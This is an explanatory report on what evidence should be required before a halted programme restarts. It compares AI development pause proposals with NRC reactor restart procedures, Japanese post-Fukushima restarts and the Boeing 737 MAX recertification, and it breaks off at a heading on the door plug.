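# What evidence should be required before a halted technology programme resumes

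## What is a restart condition?

A restart condition is what must be true, or what someone must show, before a dangerous activity may resume after a halt. For example, operators shut down a nuclear reactor after a fault, aviation authorities ground a type of aircraft after a crash, or biologists suspend a class of experiments, and someone must later decide whether the work may resume. Any such stop counts as a halt, whether a government orders it or the people doing the work choose it. People debating artificial intelligence (AI) usually call a halt a "pause", while biologists have tended to call it a "moratorium".

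Stopping a programme is often easier to justify than restarting it. A suspicion may be enough to stop, and people who act on one may not have time to write down what would later change their minds. Treaty negotiators usually have more time, but they also tend to leave out the conditions for ending restrictions. Finke (2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose.

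The question matters in late 2026 because leaders of major AI companies have called for slowing the development of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea and those of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but even a slower pace means holding particular models back and then deciding when to let them proceed.

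### What a halt can stop

Some halts cover a single system, such as a reactor, an aircraft type or an AI model, while others cover a whole field of research. The two kinds call for different evidence. An engineer can open a shut reactor, find the faulty valve and compare it with valves in sister plants. A halt on a field mostly stops things that do not exist yet and so cannot be inspected. The evidence therefore has to show whether people understand the hazard well enough to handle it in whatever they build next.

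Proposals for AI differ in the same way. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model shows dangerous capabilities. Meta's framework commits it to stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes this commitment as clear but recommends more detail on how Meta would stop development and contain the model in the meantime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a much wider halt, which humanity could lift once it had "justified confidence" that advanced AI development would not cause catastrophe. Inspecting a single model could not provide that confidence. A field-wide halt also has to account for those who do not take part. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) includes this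 objection from the US Treasury: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Stopping use is also different from stopping development. When airlines park a grounded aircraft, the manufacturer's engineers keep working and develop the repair. Proposals for an AI pause usually stop development while use continues. Finke assumes a cap on the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train a model, while the public goes on using models at least as strong as today's. Grounding an aircraft cuts off flight data. An AI pause leaves plenty of data from ordinary use of existing models, but cuts off data about the stronger models it holds back, which are the ones that cause the worry.

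With AI, the line between use and development is blurred because of how companies build frontier models. The first stage is pretraining, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, over weeks or months until the model is good at predicting text and other data. Post-training then uses worked examples, human ratings and automatically graded exercises to turn this predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. The company tests the result, and its staff begin to use it internally, both for ordinary work and for research on the next model. Finally, the company releases the model to customers through an app or a paid connection, or publishes the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them.

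A pause could apply to any of these stages, and each choice lets some other work continue. If a company stops pretraining, it can still refine the models it has, and according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability increasingly come from such post-training. If it stops only release, its researchers can still use the unreleased model to build a more capable successor. Repeating this process many times is called recursive self-improvement, which many of those calling for a slowdown fear most.

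Anthropic's measures of November 2026 put holds on three separate stages, and each hold ends on different terms. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on improving later ones. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, the programs that screen a model's traffic for dangerous requests.

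### The parts of a restart rule

Suppose a clamp fails on a mountain cable car and a cabin slides some way down the rope, injuring nobody. The failure is the trigger, the event or finding that causes the halt. The safety authority has to decide the scope of the halt, which could be this line only or every line with clamps from the same maker. It then states the restart condition, for example that the clamps will hold under full load, and the evidence it will accept, perhaps a laboratory report on the broken clamp and a month of trial runs. Somebody must judge that evidence, and it matters a good deal whether the judge is the operator, the maker or an inspector paid by neither. A satisfied judge may still prefer a staged restart, in which cabins run empty at first, then with staff, then with paying passengers, and each step waits until the one before has gone well. Monitoring continues afterwards,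 with a power to close the line again. The rule should also cover the case where nobody ever meets the condition, when the authority might order a different clamp system or have the line taken down.

People easily confuse a restart condition with the evidence for it. If the condition is that the clamps will hold, the operator could complete a month of trials without showing that they will. Engineers in dangerous industries connect the condition and the evidence with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The British nuclear industry was the first to introduce safety cases formally, in 1965.

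*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides the definition of a safety case into four components. The first is an argument that explains why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. The second is the evidence itself, with its assumptions stated. The third is an objective, which must be the outcome that the system is safe enough, not just that the design follows a standard or that staff ran the best available tests. The fourth is the scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. For the cable car, a month of successful trials in July is evidence, but the operator still has to argue that a month is long enough, and the argument may not hold in icy January conditions. A safety case also stays in use for the whole life of a system, from early development to decommissioning, so if a clamp slips in the third year after reopening, the operator has to revise the argument or stop again.

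A staged restart for AI could take the form of a rising cap on compute. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which allows an increase in the compute limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement permanently. Finke envisages gradual increases. Small steps help if problems become visible at one step before they become unmanageable at the next. That assumption is fair for clamps but much less clearly so for AI models, whose abilities can change considerably from one generation to the next.

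Rule-makers can easily neglect the last part, which is what happens if the condition is never met, and the proposals that do address it differ sharply. Finke recommends a five-year international agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international deal. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Work would then restart in response to a rival, without anyone having shown that it is safer than before.

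### Four kinds of condition

The cable car's authority could write its restart condition in at least four ways, and its choice will determine what kind of evidence people collect.

A restart condition could name a date, such as "The line reopens on 1 May." Nobody can dispute whether 1 May has come, but the clamps may be as weak in May as they were in March. Finke therefore rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and low on accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks the actual risk. Developers who expected an AI agreement to lapse could also spend the interval preparing to speed up as soon as it did.

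A restart date also doesn't establish how long the pause needs to be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety research during a pause as reducing the hazard exponentially, so a hazard that starts at *w* falls to *w*e^(−*mv*) after a time *v*, where *m* is the rate at which research adds protection. If *m* is half as large, bringing the hazard down to a given level takes twice as long, and whoever sets the date has to guess *m*. In one worked case, even a pause that began at once would need 35.5 months of research to keep later hazards under the chosen ceiling, while the developer's lead over its rivals allowed only 12 months. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a pause can run its full length and still end too early even if those assumptions are wrong. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a date condition, and Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines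 plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days.

The authority could instead require the repair of a named fault, as in "The line reopens once the maker has replaced the clamps with stronger ones." This suits cases where investigators know the cause and an inspector can easily check the repair. It does not address faults that nobody has named, including whatever allowed a weak clamp to pass inspection. Anthropic's hold on releases comes close to this kind of condition. Better misuse classifiers deal with customers who want help with something dangerous, but they do little about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. "Better" also needs a numerical threshold before anyone can say that the company has met the condition.

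A third version sets a general standard of safety: "The line reopens when the operator shows that the chance of a fall is below one in ten million rides." This standard also covers faults it doesn't name. It is hard to show that the standard has been met, because no operator can run enough trial rides to observe so small a chance directly. Somebody also has to choose the number. The nearest equivalent for AI is progress in preparedness, which means safety research together with society's capacity to absorb the effects of AI. Finke gives this condition the best rating of any for accuracy but only a middling one for verifiability, and calls how to determine such progress an open problem.

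A restart condition that requires an absence of AI-related incidents is easy to verify, as Finke grants, but a lack of incidents while the limits are in force is weak evidence that development without them would be safe. Anyone who wanted the limits to stay could also stage an incident.

Or the authority could ask for consent: "The line reopens if the valley's residents vote for it." Consent can settle whether the people exposed to a risk think the benefit is worth it, which no measurement can. It doesn't settle whether they have judged the risk correctly, or who should get a vote, given that most of the passengers may be tourists. States can fall back on consent when a treaty has no exit clause, because the law of treaties lets the parties end an agreement at any time if they all agree. Finke scores that arrangement as only moderately accurate. The parties may agree to lift the limits when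 the risk hasn't fallen, or the limits may stay in place after the danger has passed.

Working rules often combine these kinds of condition. Anthropic's delay to pretraining has a date, January, and a general standard, because the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Finke's proposal combines a date with consent.

### Burden of proof

Evidence about safety is often inconclusive, so a restart rule also needs a burden of proof, which determines whether the programme resumes or stays stopped in that case. Suppose the old clamps failed about once in 50,000 trips. The maker fits new ones, and the operator runs 2,000 trial trips without a failure. The old clamps would have passed the same trial about 96 times in 100, so the result shows almost nothing about whether the new ones are safer. Given this evidence, the line stays shut if the operator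 must prove that the new clamps are safer, but it can reopen if the inspector must prove that they are not.

The wording of a restart condition often assigns the burden of proof without anyone discussing it. "Justified confidence" puts the burden on those who want to resume, because doubt keeps the halt in place. A bare date puts it on those who want to stay stopped, because they have to win an extension once the day arrives. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, research use may begin on the fifteenth day unless somebody at the company decides otherwise. For the January date, the burden is on paper with those who want to start training, since unsatisfactory progress means more delay. But the company that wants to train the model also decides whether progress is satisfactory, which makes the burden lighter.

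## How does a nuclear regulator decide that a shut reactor may run again?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, has three chapters in its inspection manual on restarting a reactor after a long shutdown. Chapter 0350 covers plants that shut because of a serious event or persistently poor performance. Chapter 0375 covers long shutdowns for other reasons, and Chapter 2562 covers reactors that their owners had permanently retired. Most shutdowns need none of these procedures. Plants stop for refuelling every year or two and start again under ordinary inspection.

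### Chapter 0350, step by step

The current version of Chapter 0350, the NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), builds on the ratings the NRC gives running plants. Inspectors grade each problem they find by how much it adds to the risk of an accident, from green (very little) through white and yellow to red. Operators also report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC combines these grades and indicators in a table called the Action Matrix, in which column 1 means normal performance and column 5 means unacceptable.

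A plant in column 5 enters the 0350 process. Managers consider every quarter whether to move a column 4 plant into it, and a significant operational event can also bring a plant in. The regional administrator, who heads the NRC's regional office, decides doubtful cases with the agreement of the reactor office at headquarters. They consider how long the shutdown will last and how much the operator still has to find out. An operator that understands the fault and has a suitable repair plan may stay under ordinary inspection, while one that is still discovering problems is more likely to enter the process. This test is sensible because repairs based on an incomplete diagnosis may leave faults in place. A formal order or a confirmatory action letter usually keeps the plant shut. The letter records what the operator has agreed to do before restart.

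The regional administrator then appoints an oversight panel. Its chair is normally a senior executive from the regional office and its vice chair a director from headquarters. The members usually include the manager of the plant's licence and the senior resident inspector, who works at the site. A quorum needs the chair or vice chair and three others, with at least one member from headquarters, so the regional staff who deal with the operator every week can't clear the plant by themselves. However, everyone on the NRC's list of typical members works for the NRC.

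The panel's main job is to draw up a restart checklist. The operator proposes its own list of problems, NRC staff look for problems independently, and the two sides then try to agree on the contents. Each entry gives the issue, its root cause, the corrective action, who is responsible and which inspection report covers it. Some of the NRC's criteria for adding an issue are clear-cut. Any finding rated white or worse qualifies, even if unrelated to the reason for the shutdown, and so does any cited violation of the plant's licence. Other criteria are much looser, such as one covering any condition in which the NRC "lacks assurance" that the operator can or will run the plant without undue risk. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, since the NRC can keep such an item open without showing that the plant is dangerous.

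Inspectors use their standard procedures to work through the checklist where possible. A shut plant may have too little running equipment to sample, so the panel designs extra inspections where the standard ones are not enough. Inspectors at the operator's other plants also watch for failing equipment, because the repair may be diverting money from those sites. Once the operator has finished its work, a team inspects the whole plant's readiness, and the panel considers whether to keep inspectors on site around the clock during startup.

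The checklist must also track an assessment of safety culture, the shared habits and attitudes that determine whether people at a plant put safety first and report problems. The operator commissions a third-party evaluation, which the panel reviews. The panel also makes its own assessment if necessary, but the NRC lets it rely on one from about the previous nine months if little has changed at the site.

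The public can follow the process and comment on it. The panel should meet the operator in public about once a quarter, and it may ask for comments from residents, state and local officials, tribal governments and other federal agencies. When the other checks are complete, the panel holds the last public meeting near the plant, as close as possible to the restart date but before the NRC has authorised the restart. The panel must deal with the comments, but nobody outside the federal government has a veto under this process.

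When the checklist is complete, the panel sends the regional administrator a written recommendation with its reasons. The administrator can approve the restart only if two senior officials at headquarters agree. If the plant shut under an order, the NRC's commissioners or its chief executive may also have to approve.

The panel normally stays in place for one or two quarters after restart and reviews the plant's performance after each. To return to ordinary oversight, the operator must have run the plant safely, shown overall improvement and put controls on whatever caused the shutdown. One or two quarters is a short time to collect that evidence. The NRC's *Implementation of the Reactor Oversight Process at Reactor Facilities* (2025), in its guidance on other long shutdowns, treats the count of unplanned shutdowns as valid only once the reactor has run for 2,400 hours, or 100 days, within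 four quarters. The index for the systems that limit an accident needs at least four quarters of data. A panel could therefore return a plant to ordinary oversight before one of the main measures used there has enough data to be valid.

### Davis-Besse

The NRC applied Chapter 0350 to Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant owned by the utility FirstEnergy. The plant shut for refuelling in February 2002, and in March workers found a cavity in the steel head, or lid, of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressurised coolant.

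The rules in force at the time, NRC's *Oversight of Operating Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition with Performance Problems* (2001), let a plant enter the process only if it was shut, was under a regulatory hold and had ratings in one of the two worst columns. Davis-Besse did not fully meet these conditions, because its ratings had been good until workers found the hole. The NRC set up a panel anyway, and in 2005, on the advice of its own Davis-Besse task force, it changed the entry conditions to include a significant operational event.

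The panel issued its checklist in August 2002. The first items were the technical and organisational root causes of the corrosion. The hardware items included a replacement head, which FirstEnergy bought from an unfinished plant in Michigan, and the sump that would recirculate cooling water after an accident. Others covered the programmes that should have caught the leak, the accuracy of the records the company had sent to the NRC, and the readiness of the operators. The panel later added the high-pressure injection pumps, which debris could have damaged in an accident. That fault was unrelated to the corroded head, so a restart condition that only required a new head would have missed it.

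Inspectors could check most of the hardware directly. In September 2003, for example, FirstEnergy held the reactor's cooling system at normal operating pressure and temperature for a week and looked for leaks.

Safety culture was much harder to check. FirstEnergy's own investigation had concluded that managers put production ahead of safety. The company brought in outside specialists to interview and survey the staff, and also rated itself against its own criteria. NRC inspectors examined the methods behind both assessments and talked to employees. A staff survey in November 2003 gave worse results in several departments than one earlier that year, and the NRC investigated why before approving the restart. The survey could show a decline, but nobody had set a score at which the culture would be good enough.

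The panel also had little guidance on safety culture, which the NRC's 2001 list of a panel's responsibilities did not mention. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the NRC for lacking a way to assess safety culture at the plants it regulates. The NRC revised Chapter 0350 in 2006 to reflect that its oversight now covered safety culture more fully.

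The NRC approved the restart in March 2004 with an order requiring FirstEnergy to pay for five years of annual outside assessments of its operations, engineering, safety culture and correction of problems. FirstEnergy also had to stop the reactor partway through the next fuel cycle and inspect the vessel again. The panel stayed until 2005, well beyond the usual two quarters. This follow-up made sense because inspectors could check the new head before restart, but they could not know whether managers who had behaved well during two years of intense scrutiny would continue to do so when it ended.

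### Long shutdowns and retired reactors

Chapter 0375 applies when a plant has been shut for six months or more, or is expected to be, for reasons unrelated to its operator's performance, such as an unexpected technical problem. Regional managers may choose not to use it, and the panel is optional. The plant keeps its place in the normal rating system. The NRC used to apply parts of Chapter 0350 in these cases, but decided that its "negative connotations" were unfair to operators who had done nothing seriously wrong, and issued separate guidance in 2011 as Chapter 0351. That number was so close to 0350 that the stigma carried over, so the NRC renumbered the chapter 0375.

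A shutdown can create new risks even when nobody was at fault. Operators get out of practice, especially at sites with a single reactor, where they can't take shifts on a running unit. Equipment not needed during the shutdown may also miss manufacturer updates. The NRC therefore suggests that inspectors check whether the staff are ready as well as whether the original fault is gone.

Once a reactor's owner has certified that the reactor has shut down for good and that its fuel has been removed, the licence no longer allows anyone to run the reactor or load fuel into it. To restart it, the owner must request an exemption from that rule and ask the NRC to restore the licence conditions that applied when the plant was running. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program for Restart of Reactor Facilities* (Chapter 2562, 2025) covers the inspections that accompany this review. A restart panel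 oversees them, and inspectors sample what matters most for risk, including restored equipment, operator training, emergency plans and work left unfinished when the plant closed.

The panel in Chapter 2562 also keeps a list of issues to resolve before restart, but it has more discretion over the contents. An issue goes on the list if the panel and the regional office believe it needs to be resolved, and there is no rule about white findings. When the work is complete, the operator may send the NRC a letter stating that the plant is ready. The panel gives its own assessment to the regional administrator and the head of the reactor office, who then determine "whether any NRC action is warranted". That wording is weaker than Chapter 0350's signed authorisation, although the NRC does promise to verify safety before restart. Officials have already decided during the licensing review whether to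 permit the restart, and the final inspections mainly give them a chance to object.

The first reactor to go through this process is Palisades in Michigan, which closed in May 2022. Its new owner, Holtec, had taken it over to dismantle it but soon decided to restart it. Holtec asked for the exemption in September 2023. While handling this case, the NRC was also writing the general rule, Chapter 2562, which it issued in April 2025. It approved Palisades' return to operation in July 2025.

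Fuel loading at Palisades began at the end of August 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), Holtec announced a hold on 21 September because a fuel assembly had tilted after the loading machine released it. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it. In October, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (Carmody and Smith, 2026) reported that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, thought the plant might restart by the end of November. On 30 November, the plant had all 204 fuel assemblies in place but was still in cold shutdown, with its coolant below 93 degrees Celsius.

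The rest of the restart happens in stages. Holtec still has to test the control and safety systems and bring the coolant up to normal temperature and pressure before it starts a chain reaction, connects the generator to the grid and raises the power in steps. A leaking valve, for instance, could show up while the coolant is hot but the reactor is not yet producing power, when the leak is much easier to deal with.

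Crane, in Pennsylvania, is further behind. It is the former Three Mile Island unit 1, which ran until 2019 and stands beside the reactor that partly melted in 1979. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported in late September that the review had found no significant environmental impact. The owner, Constellation, had asked the NRC to approve an exemption and three licence amendments, and it expects to restart the plant in 2027. NRC officials had told a public meeting in July that the work was on track for mid-2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026).

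The US government has a stake in these restarts. The Department of Energy office that helped the NRC with Crane's environmental review had also lent Constellation $1 billion for the project, as World Nuclear News noted. The Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) describes an unprecedented attempt to bring back three closed plants, largely because data centres need the power. The NRC has also proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules under an executive order that directs it to encourage new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. None of this shows that inspectors at either plant have lowered their standards, but the government's goals matter more when a restart rule leaves more to officials' discretion.

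### Japan after Fukushima

Japan had to decide whether to restart a whole fleet of reactors. After an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, its other reactors gradually stopped, though most had no known fault. In 2012 the government created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). In 2013 the NRA issued stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents. It applied them to existing plants as well as new ones, so a reactor that had operated legally for decades now had to meet requirements that did not exist when it was designed.

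The NRA reviews the plant's basic design, then the detailed construction plans and operating rules, and inspects the finished work. The first reactor to restart under the new standards was Sendai 1, in August 2015. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 brought the number restarted to 15 in January 2026. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and owners have since decided to scrap many of the others.

The review can also end in refusal, as it did in November 2024, when the NRA rejected Tsuruga 2, the first reactor it had turned down under the 2013 standards. Those standards forbid important reactor buildings on top of an active fault, which usually means one that may have moved in the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. Geologists had found a fault near the reactor, and the operator, Japan Atomic Power, could not rule out that it was active or that it continued under the building. The NRA did not have to prove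 either. Because the reactor can't be moved, the company could only look for better geological evidence, and it said it would do so and apply again.

Before restarting a reactor that has passed the review, utilities also seek the consent of the prefecture's governor and the host town. No statute requires this, but utilities treat it as necessary. The practice rests on custom and on safety agreements between utilities and local governments. For example, Units 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which belongs to TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, passed the main NRA review in 2017. In 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from moving fuel at the site because of security failures, including an employee who had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card. It lifted the ban at the end of 2023. The governor of Niigata gave consent only in November 2025, about eight years after the units passed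 the review. Unit 6 started in January 2026, stopped within days because of an alarm in its control-rod equipment, and started again in February.

Residents can also ask a court to stop a reactor that the NRA has approved. In March 2016 a court in Otsu barred the operation of Takahama 3, which was running at the time, and Takahama 4. A higher court lifted that order a year later. In 2017 the Hiroshima High Court stopped Ikata 3 because it could not rule out danger to the site from an eruption of Mount Aso, about 130 kilometres away. The same court reversed the decision nine months later, in 2018. The facts about the volcano had hardly changed, so the rulings differed mostly in how much doubt the judges would accept.

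In 2021 a court in Mito barred another plant, Tokai 2, from operating because local evacuation plans were inadequate for the more than 900,000 people living within 30 kilometres. The NRA does not review these plans, so a reactor could meet every technical standard and still be barred because of them.

### Whose measurements?

Regulators can't make every measurement themselves. *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (Nguyen, 2025) reports on two months of NRC restart inspections by a team of 21. The inspectors walked through parts of the plant, watched workers take samples from a waste tank, and watched technicians calibrate a radiation monitor, both in the control room and at the detector. They read the calibration records for another monitor and reports of the operator's ultrasonic tests on a set of welds in the emergency cooling system. They also completed initial reviews of the operator's plans for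 returning 24 systems to service and began reviewing the plans for 12 more.

The team found no violations of more than minor significance. That is good evidence about the work the inspectors watched, but weaker evidence about the welds, where they relied on someone else's readings. Because the welds are still there, an inspector who doubted a report could ask for another test. Much of what is on a restart checklist can be tested again in the same way, which is a large part of why the conditions are checkable.

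It helps less when the operator misleads the regulator and nobody orders a second look. In late 2001 NRC staff were considering an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year so that its nozzles could be inspected. FirstEnergy gave them assurances, some false, about earlier inspections of the vessel head, and the NRC let the plant run until February. In 2006 the company paid $28 million under an agreement that deferred its prosecution over those statements. In 2020 the NRA discovered that Japan Atomic Power had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application for Tsuruga, and the NRA later suspended its review while it investigated.

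The problem was harder to detect at Hamaoka, a plant on Japan's Pacific coast. Its owner, Chubu Electric, had to calculate the strongest shaking the plant should be able to withstand. The company told the NRA that it simulated 20 possible ground motions and used the one closest to their average. In January 2026 it disclosed that staff had apparently generated many such sets and chosen among them, or had picked the motion they wanted and then assembled a set that made it look average. The NRA halted its review of the plant. Inspecting the site or testing welds would not have revealed the problem, because it lay in simulations the company had left out of its application. The NRA had broadly accepted the resulting ground motion in 2023 and began asking questions only after a tip-off in 2025.

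## What had to be shown before grounded aircraft and spacecraft could fly again?

Aircraft of one type share a design, so a fault in one may be present in hundreds of others. Aviation authorities that suspect a design fault usually ground the whole type. The manufacturer then has to show that a changed design is safe, and mechanics have to make the change on every aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process after two crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

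Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), part of the flight-control software. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit higher and further forward. Near a stall, they make the pilot's control column feel lighter than US rules allow, so Boeing added MCAS to correct this. If a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

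### Why the MAX kept flying after the first crash

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, issued an emergency directive nine days after the Lion Air crash. The directive gave pilots a procedure to follow if the stabiliser moved by itself, but it required no change to the aircraft and did not mention MCAS by name.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the Boeing 737 Max would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years, if nobody fixed the fault, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The agency assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of about 45 years. It also assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

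The MAX kept flying because the FAA believed the emergency directive would be enough while Boeing changed the software. Aerospace America reported that Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, defended the decision to Congress on these grounds. On the FAA's figures, with only a few hundred MAXs in service, the chance of another accident in the next five months was one or two per cent if accidents came at an even rate. But this depended on how well crews would respond. Two crews had already met the fault, on consecutive days in the same aircraft, and one had crashed.

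In 2022 a National Academies of Sciences panel made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method of estimating risk. The FAA would not discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian.

Ethiopia grounded the MAX on the day of the Ethiopian crash, and China did so the next day (Fehrm, 2020, *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*). The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite tracking data and wreckage suggested that the two crashes had a common cause. China had acted on suspicion, but the FAA wanted evidence of a link first, and so put the burden of proof on those who wanted to ground the aircraft.

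### What Boeing and the airlines had to change

In its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA (2020) identified seven problems and the correction for each.

| Problem | Correction |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on a single sensor | The software compares both sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could push the nose down again and again | MCAS can act only once each time the nose is too high |
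| Repeated commands could move the stabiliser too far for pilots to counter | A limit leaves pilots enough control with the column alone |
| Crews could not manage the stabiliser and several warnings at once | Eight new or revised procedures in the flight manual, and more training |
| The warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display | New display software provides the warning on every MAX |
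| A rare fault in a flight computer could also move the stabiliser | The computers check each other and shut off wrong commands |
| Nobody noticed that the Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor was miscalibrated | The sensor repair manual adds a final independent check |

The FAA also required, more broadly, that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew performed an emergency procedure. The case for the new design therefore did not require assuming that nearly every crew would respond within 10 seconds.

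Some of the corrections fixed faults that had played no part in either crash. Engineers found the flight-computer fault when they reviewed the whole system that moves the stabiliser. Boeing also found that some of the wires to the stabiliser's motor ran too close together to meet US rules, so it had to separate or reroute them. As with the pumps at Davis-Besse, a restart condition limited to the known cause would not have covered these problems.

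The FAA published a draft of the required changes in August 2020, considered public comments and lifted the grounding on 18 November. The final rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2020), required owners to install the new flight-control and display software, revise the flight manual and change the wiring before an aircraft could fly again. Aviation Today (2020) reported that each aircraft also needed a sensor test and a check flight before it carried passengers.

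US airline pilots had to complete special training, some of it in a simulator. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. The FAA had to approve each US airline's revised training programme, so airlines could not resume flights as soon as the grounding ended, as AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reported.

### Who tested the changes

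The FAA normally authorises some Boeing employees to decide whether parts of a design comply with the rules. For the MCAS changes, FAA staff made all of these decisions themselves. More than 40 of them worked full time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. The FAA carried out about 50 hours of flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of tests by Boeing, so most of the raw evidence still came from the company whose design had failed.

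A Senate committee reported in December 2020 that Boeing staff had coached test pilots before a simulator test of how fast crews react when the stabiliser moves by itself. Coaching could make crews look faster than they are. This weakened the case for the new design less than it would have weakened the case for the old one, because the FAA now required that safety not depend on a quick response. But it showed that the company still had some influence over the evidence. The FAA had also answered fewer than half of the committee's 30 requests for information, according to AIN's *Senate Report Blasts FAA and Boeing Over Max Recertification* (2020).

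The FAA also asked a Technical Advisory Board to examine the corrections as Boeing developed them. The members came from NASA, the US Air Force, a federal transport research centre and the FAA itself, and none had worked on the original certification. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the agency dealt with all of the board's recommendations on the return to service before lifting the grounding. In September 2020, regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried out the new procedures and training at London's Gatwick Airport.

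### Regulators who reached their own decisions

Aviation authorities usually accept most of the technical findings of the country where the manufacturer is based, because repeating the work would be expensive and they trust one another to do it properly. The MAX damaged that trust. The FAA invited nine foreign authorities to join a review of the original certification, and in October 2019 the reviewers reported that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked. Boeing had spread the information over several documents instead of presenting MCAS as a complete system. The House Transportation Committee later found that the FAA had delegated too much of its oversight to Boeing.

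In 2019, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set four conditions for the Boeing 737 MAX to return to service: EASA had to approve the design changes itself, complete its own broader review, be satisfied that the causes of the two crashes were well enough understood, and ensure that crews had adequate training. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) summarises the review, which went beyond MCAS to other parts of the flight controls. EASA's pilots also flew the modified aircraft. The agency cleared the MAX in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA.

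EASA accepted the main corrections but added some requirements. It let pilots pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning, which shakes the control column and had distracted both crews. It also temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision approaches on autopilot. Boeing agreed to develop another source of data on the aircraft's angle to the air, so that pilots and software would not depend on two sensors alone. The FAA hadn't made this improvement or a way to silence the warning a condition for flight, but in December 2022 the US Congress required Boeing to provide both on American aircraft.

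Transport Canada flew its own tests and cleared the MAX in January 2021. It also let pilots silence the stall warning and set its own training requirements. China's three conditions covered the design changes, pilot training and clear findings from the crash investigations. Its regulator test-flew the aircraft in August 2021 and approved it that December, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. China and the United States were in a wider trade dispute at the time, so it is hard to know how much of the delay was about safety.

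These reviews were only partly independent. The regulators used their own experts and made their own decisions, and some made their own test flights. However, the FAA noted that they all examined the same data from Boeing. They could disagree about what a test result meant, but they might all have missed anything Boeing had left out.

### The door plug

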